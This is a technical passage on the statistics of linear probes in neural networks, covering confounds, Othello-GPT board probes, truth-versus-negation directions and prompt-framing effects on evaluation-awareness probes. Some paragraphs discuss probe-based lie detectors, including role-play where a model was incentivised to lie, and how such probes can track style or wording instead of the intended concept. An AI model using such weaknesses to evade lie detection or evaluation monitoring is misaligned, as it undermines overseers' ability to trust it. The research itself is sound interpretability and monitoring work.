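A component that has no real relation to the target can get a large weight if its variance is very small, say 0.00001. With 1,000 examples and a target of variance 1, chance alone typically gives it a covariance of about 0.0001 with the target. Without a penalty, its weight is about 10, while a component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8. The useless component dominates the probe's direction, although it barely affects the score because its values are so small. A penalty with $\lambda/n = 0.01$ reduces its weight to about 0.01 and leaves the useful component's weight almost unchanged.

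Emneby and colleagues found an extreme case of this in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. Their unpenalised probe read the target most accurately, but the largest angle between its plane of weights and the plane that best controlled the network's predictions was 89.8°. Adding a penalty reduced the angle to 28.9° but increased the squared error about 40-fold. Chance covariances cannot explain this result, because the data included every sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues did not determine where the small covariances came from.

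As the penalty grows, the weights turn towards $\mathrm{Cov}[x, T]$, which is again the difference of means. This fits the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, where penalties brought the weights closer to the true pattern but did not make them match it. A strong penalty therefore does not protect against a confound that is part of that covariance.

### Weight on a nuisance variable when the target would suffice

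In the confounding example, the probe gained accuracy by using $N$. One might expect it to leave $N$ alone if the reading of $T$ were good enough on its own. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this need not be so. They make the following assumptions:

- The activation splits into two blocks of entries, one for the target and one for the nuisance variable, and stays fixed while the probe is trained.
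- A linear classifier on the target block alone can classify every training example correctly.
- Among the training examples closest to the boundary of the best such classifier, the nuisance block alone also suffices to predict the target.
- Training maximises the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, and the activations are centred on zero.

Under these assumptions, the trained probe always gives the nuisance block some weight. A small example shows why. Let each block have one entry, and take three examples with $T = +1$, plus their mirror images with $T = -1$ and all signs reversed:

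| Target entry | Nuisance entry | Distance from boundary, target entry only | Distance from boundary, both entries weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both classifiers get all six examples right, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. Max-margin training therefore produces equal weights. With these weights, changing the nuisance entry of the first example from 1 to −1 and leaving the target entry alone lowers that example's score from 2 to 0, exactly on the boundary.

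In the general argument, we turn the classifier's weights by a small angle $\theta$ towards the nuisance block. The examples nearest the decision boundary lose a fraction of about $\theta^2/2$ of their distance from it but gain an amount proportional to $\theta$, which is larger when $\theta$ is small enough. Examples further away may lose distance, but for a small enough angle they stay further from the boundary than the nearest ones.

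Few people train probes by maximising the margin directly, but logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if training goes on for long enough and some linear classifier gets all of the training data right. Perfectly separable training data are not unusual when activations have thousands of entries and there are only a few thousand examples. The assumption of separate blocks is less realistic, although Kumar and colleagues chose it to make the target as easy as possible for the probe to isolate. The theorem shows only that the weight is not zero, so the weight could be negligible.

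Their experiments suggest that it often isn't. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only data in which negation words such as "never" didn't help predict the answer. They then trained probes for negation and repeatedly deleted the directions these probes found. This should have had no effect on the judgements about contradiction. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' training data, the deletions eventually reduced the accuracy of those judgements to chance, because the probes' directions also contained information about contradiction.

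Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score to measure such reliance. It compares the accuracy of a classifier with that of a clean classifier on examples that break the correlation. The confounded probe in the numerical example above scores $1 - 46.1/84.1 = 0.45$. A score of 0 would mean that the two classifiers were equally accurate on those examples.

Klein also measures nuisance sensitivity, which is the change in the score when $N$ flips and $T$ stays the same, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes in data where $T$ and $N$ are unrelated. It is 1.10 for the confounded logistic probe above, so flipping $N$ moves the score further than flipping $T$. Klein then simulated activations with 256 entries and perpendicular directions for $T$ and $N$. Sensitivity rose from about 0 when the two variables were unrelated in training to about 0.75 when they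 agreed 90% of the time. On real text, probes with equivalent accuracy can differ several-fold in sensitivity.

### Overlapping directions

Removing the correlation from the training data does not always reduce the sensitivity to zero. If the network stores $T$ and $N$ along overlapping directions, a change in $N$ also shifts the activation along $u$.

Suppose that $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and a cosine similarity of $k$, that $T$ and $N$ are unrelated in the training data, and that the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The difference of means then points exactly along $u$. Flipping $N$ moves its score $k$ times as far as flipping $T$, so its sensitivity is $k$. For the least-squares probe, the formula for $w$ gives

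$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{w \cdot v}{w \cdot u} = \frac{k\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1 - k^2}.$$

With $k = 0.8$ the two probes compare as follows:

| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Difference of means | Least-squares probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When there is little noise, $N$ causes most of the variation in the score within each class, so cancelling it improves accuracy. The least-squares probe does this by giving $v$ a negative weight, much as it would with a suppressor. When there is a lot of noise, cancelling $N$ completely lowers accuracy, because the probe then has to point along $u - kv$. For $k = 0.8$, a probe of length 1 in that direction picks up only 0.6 times as much of the signal from $T$ as one along $u$. Training for accuracy therefore produces a probe with some leakage from $N$.

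Klein's simulation shows that accuracy barely reflects this. When $T$ and $N$ were unrelated in training, increasing the overlap raised the sensitivity of standard probes by more than 0.8 but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03. The noise in that simulation was strong, and both logistic and difference-of-means probes inherited the overlap. Klein found that logistic probes inherited much less of the overlap on restaurant reviews, where the target is easier to read, as the formula would suggest.

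The effects of correlation and overlap can also add up. If $T$ and $N$ have correlation $r$ in training, the difference of means points along $u + rv$, and its sensitivity is $(k + r)/(1 + kr)$. When $k$ and $r are both 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.98, so flipping the nuisance variable moves the score almost as far as flipping the target.

The difference of means is more reproducible than a logistic probe. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) divides the data into halves and compares the directions found in each. For English text, the two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.86 in one model and 0.88 in another, compared with 0.52 and 0.68 for logistic probes. These figures are for one fixed penalty and one choice of layer, and a different choice might favour the logistic probes more. Reproducibility is not evidence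 that a direction has isolated a feature, because if both halves of the data contain the same confound, both directions will contain it too.

The better method depends on the purpose. With balanced data, the difference of means recovers the direction along which the network stores $T$, even if that direction overlaps with others. A trained probe may give a reading of $T$ that depends less on $N$, but its weights are then less informative about that direction.

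### Which of two perfectly correlated variables a probe learns

If $T$ and $N$ agree in every training example, $r$ is 1, and accuracy on such data gives the probe no reason to prefer one over the other. What it learns then depends on how strongly each variable affects the activations. The difference of means points along $u + v$, and on a new example with $T = +1$ and $N = -1$ the noise-free score is

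$$(u - v)\cdot(u + v) = \lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

The variable with the longer vector wins. The overlap between $u$ and $v$ cancels out, so it makes no difference here.

In a recent set of experiments on the language model Qwen3-1.7B, trained probes behaved much like this. The experiments used 37 two-valued features of a text, such as whether it is in Spanish or English and whether it contains code. For almost every pair of features, a probe was trained on texts in which the two always went together, such as Spanish code versus English prose, and then tested on texts that separated them, such as Spanish prose and English code. Each probe took as input the activations averaged over the whole passage.

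Each feature could be given a single number, its strength, similar to a chess player's Elo rating. The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the probe will follow and by how much. Strengths calculated from all the other pairs correctly predicted which feature the probe would follow in the remaining pair 96.5% of the time. A feature's strength mostly reflected how far it shifted the average activation, as expected from the formula.

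The language of the text and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. Making the weaker feature more blatant, for instance by turning every sentence into a lie, changed which feature was stronger in only one of 663 pairs. A probe trained to detect lies could therefore end up detecting a difference in style if the true and false texts in its training data also differ in style.

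A feature's strength depends on the training method as well as on the model's activations. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same texts, instead of training probes, changed the ranking of the features considerably (the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.63). Short marks planted in the text, which hardly shift the average activation, were often much stronger for fine-tuning than for probes. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped fine-tuning but did little for the probes.

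Language models wrote and labelled most of the texts, and an automated research system ran many of the experiments without a detailed review of its code. The researcher behind the experiments thinks the overall story has around an 80% chance of being correct. The ranking for probes was very similar in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Adding training examples in which the two features disagree, labelled according to the weaker one, can move a probe towards that feature. The effect depended on the number of such examples, not their share of the training data.

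## Training on part of the data can hide which variable is read

When two variables agree in every training example, a probe can score equally well by reading either of them. Some variables go together in the world, but researchers can also create the agreement by choosing which examples to keep. In Othello-GPT, whether a linear probe for disc colour succeeds depends on whether the examples are restricted to positions where Black is to move, even though that condition doesn't mention the colour of any disc.

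### Probes trained on one player's turns

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compare probes that read the whole board from different layers of Othello-GPT. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game, without looking at the network, is right 61.8% of the time. The probes' accuracies, in per cent, were:

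| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty | Non-linear, black/white/empty | Linear, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear black/white probe stays near 75% accuracy from layer 1 on. A probe with one hidden layer reaches 98.7% on the same labels, and a linear probe reaches 99.6% with mine/theirs labels. The 90.9% at the top of the last column probably belongs to the activation after the first layer, because before that layer the network has not yet combined the latest move with the earlier ones. Nanda and colleagues also report 34–37% for a linear probe on an untrained network. That is worse than always guessing "empty" and about half of what Li and colleagues got from an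 untrained network, so it is of little use as a baseline.

The mine/theirs labels came from an earlier experiment. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda had noticed neurons that fired on every other move. On odd-numbered moves, one neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, and on even-numbered moves to the opposite colours. Nanda then trained three linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty: one on positions with Black to move, one on positions with White to move, and one on both.

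The probes were trained on activations taken after layer 6 (counting from 0) in 4 million random games. Nanda left out the first five and last five positions of each game because the network's activations looked odd there. At the first move, for instance, the activation vector is about 20 times as long as at any other move.

In a test on the middle moves of 100 games, the probe trained on Black's turns was almost perfect on Black's turns. It also did fairly well on White's turns, but only after Nanda swapped its "black" and "white" answers, and it was less accurate at the corners. The probe trained on White's turns showed the same pattern when tested on Black's turns, and the two probes' black-minus-white vectors were nearly negatives of each other.

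Someone who had trained and tested a probe only on Black's turns would have concluded that Othello-GPT represents black and white linearly. A held-out set would not have revealed the mistake, because it too would contain only Black's turns.

### Colour times turn

Recall that "mine" corresponds to $m = cp = +1$, where $c$ is the disc's colour and $p$ the player to move, each $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. If Black is always to move, $m = c$ for every disc. If White is always to move, $m = -c$. On a mixture of turns, because $c^2 = 1$,

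$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, m) = E[c \cdot cp] - E[c]\,E[m] = E[p] - E[c]\,E[m].$$

If each player is to move in half the positions, $E[p] = 0$. If there are also about as many black discs as white ones, $E[c] = 0$ and the two labels are uncorrelated. So the correlation between the same two labels can be 1, 0 or $-1$, depending only on whose turns are in the data. If Black is to move in 90% of the positions, the correlation is about 0.8, and a probe that reads only $m$ will get the colour of 90% of the discs right.

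Now suppose the network stores $m$ and $p$ linearly but not $c$. To get the colour, the probe needs the product $mp$, which equals $c$ because $p^2 = 1$. A cut-off on a weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ could get three of the four combinations right, for example by answering "black" only when the disc is "mine" and Black is to move. But logistic regression doesn't find this rule. When the four combinations are equally common, neither $m$ nor $p$ correlates with $c$, so the training loss is lowest when both have zero weight and the probe can only guess the colour.

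We can check this against the 75%. The network reads 59 moves of a 60-move game, so on average 30 moves have been played, leaving 34 squares occupied and 30 empty. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc gets $30 + 17 = 47$ of 64 squares right, or 73.4%. A probe that used the three-out-of-four rule instead of guessing would get $30 + 25.5 = 55.5$, or 86.7%. The observed 75.0% corresponds to 48 squares, one more than guessing would give. If the probe makes no mistakes about empty squares, it gets 18 of 34 colours right, or 53%.

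Information about empty squares is available early enough for this. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% after it. The one extra square may come from whose turn it is, which would be a weak clue to colour. A move adds discs of the mover's colour and removes some of the opponent's, so the player who has just moved tends to have more discs on the board, as White did in the worked position above (seven of ten).

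A non-linear probe can form the product itself. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, the usual hidden unit,

$$mp = \mathrm{ReLU}(m+p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-p) - 1,$$

so two hidden units per square are enough. Nanda suspects that the original non-linear probes did something like this. If so, their 98.7% is good evidence that the network tracks the board but says little about which label it uses.

The reversed answers on White's turns do not settle that question either. Suppose the network stored both colour ($c$) and mine/theirs ($m$), as $cu + mv$. The two variables agree on Black's turns, so a difference-of-means probe trained on those turns can't separate them. On White's turns its answers are reversed whenever $v$ is longer than $u$, even if $u$ is far from zero. The result for the probe trained on all moves is evidence against this case, because if colour had a usable direction of its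 own, that probe should have found it and done much better than 75%. Both results are needed to show that the linear variable is mine/theirs.

Nanda does not explain why transfer is weaker at the corners. The weaker transfer suggests that the probe for a corner puts some weight on information that does not simply change sign with the turn, but the accuracies are not enough to identify that information.

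### What a restriction does to the training data

Training on only some of the examples can hold a variable constant. When $p$ is constant, every label that differs from $c$ only on the excluded turns matches $c$ on the remaining examples. These labels include $m$, but also strange ones such as "the colour of C3 on Black's turns and the colour of D3 on White's turns". The probe's accuracy on the remaining examples is the same for all of them, however high it is and however many games there are. The obvious remedy is to test the probe on the excluded examples, as Nanda did.

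A restriction can also create correlations between variables that still vary. Suppose half of a set of statements are true and half of them sound plausible, and that truth and plausibility are unrelated. An editor now throws out the statements that are both false and implausible because they look silly. This leaves three equally large groups:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | kept | kept |
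| **False** | kept | thrown out |

All false statements now sound plausible, while only half of the true ones do. The correlation between truth and plausibility is $-0.5$, so a probe for truth can gain accuracy by giving plausibility a negative weight. This is selection bias, and it arises because the rule for keeping an example depends on both variables. Keeping only occupied squares also selects on the target, since "empty" is one of the states the probe is meant to recognise.

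Selection can also weaken correlations. In Othello, the board fills up as the game goes on, so across the whole game, whether one square is occupied correlates with whether another is. Leaving out the first and last moves removes the emptiest and fullest boards, which weakens this correlation. Nanda notes that the probes' task was somewhat easier than the original one, which covered the full game.

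Finally, training on part of the data leaves fewer examples. That hardly matters in Othello, where random games are practically unlimited and the probes of Nanda and colleagues converged after about 100,000 training samples. But sets of factual statements for language models often hold only one or two thousand examples, while an activation may have 4,096 entries. With fewer examples than entries, a linear probe can usually fit its training set perfectly. Kumar and colleagues described how a probe can put unneeded weight on nuisance variables, and a perfect fit is one of the conditions for this.

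### Truth and negation

The same algebra came up when researchers trained linear probes to tell whether a language model treats a statement as true. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let the polarity $q$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for one containing "not".

| Statement | Truth $\tau$ | Polarity $q$ | Product $\tau q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
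| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The product $\tau q$ is $+1$ when the city is in the country, whether the statement is affirmative or negated. On affirmative statements it is identical to truth, just as "mine" is identical to "black" on Black's turns.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this kind of variable "close association" and suggest that a model may represent it before, or instead of, truth. A related variable is the probability the model assigns to the text. In LLaMA-2-70B, this probability correlates with truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for statements about Spanish words. For the negated versions, the correlations are $-0.63$ and $-0.89$, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still assigns "France" a higher probability than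 any other country.

Text probability does not fully explain what Marks and Tegmark's probes read. A probe they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did well on statements about Spanish words but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probes trained on city statements and their negations generalised better than those trained on the affirmative statements alone. Most of that gain was on negated statements about Spanish words, so the probes' handling of "not" generalised to a new topic.

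The same problem can arise without negation. If every training sentence has the form "x is larger than y", a sentence is true exactly when its first number is the larger one. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wrote the structure down as a model of the activation. For a statement on topic $i$,

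$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau q\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average activation, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction for the product. For affirmative statements, true and false differ along $t_G + t_P$. For negated ones they differ along $t_G - t_P$. This makes it possible to estimate both vectors from the four kinds of statement in the table. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a later study of small language models, does exactly that: *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes the truth direction for each polarity, then uses their sum for $t_G$ and their difference for $t_P$.

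The result again depends on which vector is longer. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements gives a centred negated statement a score of $\tau\left(\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2\right)$. It should therefore classify negated statements correctly if $t_G$ is longer, fail if the two are equally long, and give reversed answers if $t_P$ is longer. Its accuracy on affirmative statements would be high in all three cases.

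Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where a classifier trained on affirmative statements did not accurately classify negated ones. They then fitted the general direction $t_G$ and the product direction $t_P$ on both polarities and tested each on a topic left out of the fit. $t_G$ did well on both polarities. $t_P$ did well on affirmative statements, but its accuracy was near zero on negated ones.

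They also built a lie detector from $t_G$ and a separate direction for polarity. It was right 93.9% of the time on unseen topics, but logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements reached 94.5%. Accuracy on this test therefore depended on including both polarities, not on the special method. The method had a clearer advantage on role-play scenarios in which the model had an incentive to lie, where it scored 95% against 79% for logistic regression. However, that test had only 104 clear-cut replies, which one of the researchers had sorted by hand.

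Later work shows that the balance between the two directions shifts with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they ranked nearly all false statements above the true ones. The probes began to generalise to negated statements in the middle layers.

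| Layer | Share of truth-related variance along $t_P$ | Share along $t_G$ | Affirmative-only probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | in transition |
| Middle layers | shrinking | larger | generalises well |

The formula predicts this pattern if we treat the shares of variance as rough stand-ins for the squared lengths. The pattern also means that the two equally important directions at layer 12 are a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how it represents truth. The early probes, which Poulis and colleagues describe as capturing sentence polarity, more exactly capture the product of truth and polarity. Polarity itself is constant in the affirmative training set, so it could not have helped the probes there.

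The balance also seems to depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements in six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and tested only one layer per model. Since the same probe can go from reversed to accurate between layers of the same model, some of the differences between models might come from the choice of layer.

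A model may also need a product of this kind for its task. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave two language models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim about the same event must be true. The answer depends on the product of the two polarities. To distinguish this product from its factors, they used pairs of prompts that differed in one polarity, which reverses the product, and pairs that differed in both, which does not change it. They swapped parts of the activations between such prompts and found evidence that both models represent the relation between the polarities and use it to answer. They judged each candidate by its worst result across the controls, so that a good average could not hide a failure on one of them.

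### Other conditions that stay fixed

Adding negated statements only deals with polarity. If all the training statements are in English, truth coincides with "truth if the statement is in English, falsehood otherwise", so a direction that works on both polarities may still mix these two variables. The same problem can arise when they all share a topic. After Bürger and colleagues removed both $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, a linear classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities, presumably by using features that correlate with truth only within that topic.

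The prompt is another condition that often stays fixed. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth probes for simple facts were almost at right angles to those trained without the question. Probes trained with different versions of the question were closely aligned with each other. The researchers also replaced the final colon with a full stop so that both prompts ended on the same token, and the results were consistent in the layers where truth directions emerge.

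Conversational format can also affect how well a truth probe generalises. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions generalise well between short conversations that end on a lie, but not across all formats. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a truth probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements, but without the markers that surround messages in a chat, can struggle in chat settings.

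Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a single choice of wording matters when studying evaluation awareness, which is whether a model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually look for it by taking the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. A test can be announced in many ways, and a study that uses only one cannot separate the announcement from its wording.

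Noël wrote six test framings and six ordinary-use framings, put the same task texts into each, and computed directions for all 36 pairs of a test framing and an ordinary-use framing. Directions from the same pair, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all pairs, 40% was specific to the test framing and 32% to the ordinary-use framing.

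These shares explain the average similarity. Of the other 35 pairs, 25 have neither framing in common with a given pair, five share its test framing and five share its ordinary-use framing. If the three parts are unrelated, the expected average is

$$\frac{25(0.273) + 5(0.273 + 0.399) + 5(0.273 + 0.315)}{35} \approx 0.375,$$

which matches the measured 0.3749. So two studies that have neither framing in common should expect a similarity of about 0.27, although each would find its own direction almost perfectly reproducible.

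The choice of framing also changed how evaluation awareness appeared to vary with model size. Two earlier studies, by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek, had reported opposite trends. Noël tested four Qwen2.5 models and found that the correlation between a probe's score and the logarithm of model size ranged from $-0.99$ to $+0.94$, depending on the pair of framings. With only four models, chance alone could easily produce correlations of both signs. But the slope for a given pair was similar on separate halves of the test items (a reliability of 0.87), so the differences between framings are mostly real.

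Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Adding test items would hardly help to rank the models, because the ranking changes with the framing. Averaging over more framings helps much more, and Noël estimates that a dependable comparison needs about nine or ten of them under favourable assumptions. The figures depend on the 36 combinations and the few models tested. They changed considerably in two other model families, though the model's share of the variance stayed small.

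The 400 prompts in the test set also had a fixed condition, because the "test" examples were artificial multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" examples were real requests from users. A classifier that used only word counts, without any model's activations, told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" pointed to a test and words such as "write" to ordinary use. A direction that responds to multiple-choice format would therefore also score well on these prompts, whether or not the model represents that it is being tested.

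## When the probe trained on the target data is the less accurate one

In the 6 × 6 replication of Othello-GPT, a probe for disc colour was less accurate when trained only on occupied squares than when trained on all squares, even though empty squares have no colour. At first sight, the probe trained on all squares seems to have learned something about colour from the empty ones.

### The two probes

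The replication's first probe classified every square as theirs, empty or mine. Its accuracy peaked at over 98% in layers 5 and 6. A separate probe that only distinguished empty from occupied squares was right 99.99% of the time.

The author therefore split the task in two and trained a new theirs/mine probe on occupied squares alone, hoping that it would pick out the relevant features better without empty squares in the training data. About half of the squares in the data are empty, and the occupied ones are evenly split between theirs and mine, so class imbalance was not a problem.

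There were now two ways to read the colour of a disc:

- the **direct probe**, trained on occupied squares to tell theirs from mine;
- the **difference probe**, which subtracts the three-way probe's "mine" weights from its "theirs" weights.

The direct probe was less accurate than the difference probe. The author reports 99.1% for the difference probe in layer 5 but gives no figure for the direct probe and no error bars, so the gap could be several percentage points or a few hundredths of one.

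The author called the result strange and suggested that the empty squares might carry some information. For instance, a disc can't have been flipped if all but one of its neighbouring squares are empty.

That is true of the game, but it does not explain the gap. Training only on occupied squares removes the examples in which the target square is empty. Both probes still take the whole activation as input, so when C2 is occupied they receive the same traces of its neighbours, B2 and D2. The direct probe also had plenty of training examples in which C2 was occupied and its neighbours were empty. If the difference probe makes better use of empty neighbours, its training must have given it better weights.

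### Both probes have the same form

A three-way linear probe computes a score for each state and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot x + b_k}}{e^{w_T \cdot x + b_T} + e^{w_M \cdot x + b_M} + e^{w_E \cdot x + b_E}}, \qquad k \in \{T, M, E\},$$

where $T$, $M$ and $E$ stand for theirs, mine and empty. Dividing the probability of $T$ by that of $M$ cancels the denominator, which leaves

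$$\ln\frac{P(T \mid x)}{P(M \mid x)} = (w_T - w_M)\cdot x + (b_T - b_M).$$

This is a weighted sum plus a constant, the same form as a two-way logistic probe. Conversely, any direct probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ matches a three-way probe with $w_T = w$, $b_T = b$, $w_M = 0$ and $b_M = 0$. Both kinds of probe can therefore express the same rules about colour, including any rule about empty neighbours.

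Adding the same vector to all three sets of weights does not change the probe's probabilities. Only the differences between the sets matter, so Lee and colleagues subtract the average before comparing two probes' weights. Nanda likewise reduced a three-way probe to two directions per square, one for colour and one for emptiness.

### Lower loss does not guarantee higher accuracy

Logistic training minimises the log loss, which is the average of $-\ln P(\text{correct answer})$. For the three-way probe, this splits into two parts. The probability of "theirs" is the probability that the square is occupied times the probability of "theirs" given that it is occupied, so

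$$L_{\text{three-way}} = L_{\text{empty or occupied}} + \pi\, L_{\text{colour}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of squares that are occupied, about one half here. $L_{\text{colour}}$ is exactly the loss that direct training minimises. Three-way training minimises the sum, so it may accept a slightly worse $L_{\text{colour}}$ in return for recognising empty squares better. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, the direct probe therefore can't have a higher log loss on occupied squares than the difference probe.

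It can still make more mistakes. In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) give an extreme example with a single input $x$. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| Share of examples | $x$ | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.05 | theirs |
| 45% | −0.05 | mine |
| 5% | −1 | theirs |
| 5% | 1 | mine |

Answering "theirs" when $x$ is positive is right 90% of the time. But the exceptions lie 20 times as far from zero as the other examples, so a linear probe that gets them wrong gives them scores far on the wrong side. The probe with the lowest log loss, 0.678, has a negative weight and is right only 10% of the time. No probe with a positive weight has a loss below 0.693, the loss from always answering 50–50.

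The probe trained on the target data can be less accurate only if the true log odds are not a linear function of the activation. Othello-GPT gives some reason to expect that, since its neuron for captures from A4 sometimes pushes discs towards the wrong colour. If the smaller model does something similar, training a probe directly might reduce its loss on a few confident errors while making it less accurate on close cases.

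The log loss would therefore be more informative than the accuracy alone. Suppose someone scored both probes on the same occupied squares:

| Direct probe compared with difference probe | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|
| Higher log loss on the training data | Training stopped too early, or a penalty on large weights held the probe back |
| Lower loss on the training data but higher loss on held-out data | Too few examples |
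| Lower loss on held-out data but lower accuracy | The true log odds are not linear |
| Lower loss and no lower accuracy | The original comparison scored the probes differently |

### How much empty squares can teach about colour

Training on occupied squares discards about half of the examples, but the discarded examples have no colour label. Both probes learn from the same labelled discs if they use the same games. The direct probe is at a disadvantage only if the experimenter fixes the total number of examples or training steps and the three-way probe ends up with more discs.

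An empty square can still affect the three-way probe's colour weights. When gradient descent processes an example in which the square is empty, it changes the colour direction by an amount proportional to

$$\bigl(P(M \mid x) - P(T \mid x)\bigr)\,x.$$

If the probe gives "theirs" a probability of 0.015 and "mine" 0.005, the factor is −0.01, so the step slightly weakens the lean towards "theirs". An empty square can only pull the colour score towards zero on activations like its own. This could help by discouraging weights that respond to something unrelated to colour. But the size of the factor never exceeds the probability the probe gives to the square being occupied, so once the probe reliably recognises empty squares, they have almost no effect on the colour weights.

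*Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (Hausman and McFadden, 1981) covers the same situation in models of consumer choice. It shows that if the softmax model is correct, dropping one option and refitting on the rest should give the same coefficients, apart from sampling error. The restricted fit is less precise because it leaves out the dropped examples. In the paper's formula, the information lost from each example is proportional to $P(\text{kept}) \times P(\text{dropped})$, which is close to zero when the model gives the dropped option a probability near 0 or 1.

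The replication's figures give a rough estimate that the empty/occupied labels add at most about 1% to the information from the colour labels. This assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated and that the three-way probe recognises empty squares as well as the separate probe did. For a yes/no question, the average of $P(1-P)$ then lies between half the error rate and the full error rate. The error rate on emptiness is 0.01%, so the average for emptiness is at most 0.0001. The error rate on colour is 0.9% among the occupied half of the squares, so the average for colour is at least 0.00225 when averaged over all squares. The information an example gives about the colour weights through emptiness is also multiplied by at most one quarter, which brings the ratio down to about 1%. This is an average over the whole activation, and the gain could be larger along directions that the colour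 labels hardly constrain.

Studies of joint and separate fitting report a wider range of efficiencies. Begg and Gray (1984) studied replacing one multi-way logistic regression with several two-way ones and found that the efficiency of the separate estimates was generally high. An efficiency of 50% means that the separate fit needs twice as many examples to be as precise as the joint fit. Bull and Donner (1993), in *A characterization of the efficiency of individualized logistic regressions*, found that efficiency can be substantially lower when the weight vectors for the different comparisons lie along the same line than when they are at right angles. Bull, Greenwood and Donner (1994), in *Efficiency of reduced logistic regression models*, reported efficiencies below 50% when the effect of interest is large, but up to 130% when it is small and the baseline category is common.

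Joint fitting can therefore have a statistical advantage, and the effect of colour is certainly large, since a probe can read it with 99% accuracy. But these results assume normally distributed inputs, and the extra information disappears when the dropped category is almost perfectly recognisable, as it is in the replication. Even an efficiency of 50% would matter only if data were scarce. A direct probe in the 6 × 6 model has 257 parameters (256 weights and a constant). With $n$ independent examples and a correct model, estimating them adds about $257/(2n)$ to the expected log loss on new data. For 100,000 occupied squares, this is 0.0013, and doubling the number of squares halves it.

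Positions from the same game resemble each other, so there are fewer independent examples than positions. But games are easy to generate. The replication generated two million for its model, and Singh and colleagues needed only 50,000 to train a three-way probe on the full-sized Othello-GPT to 99.4% accuracy. Nanda used four million and thought far fewer would have been enough.

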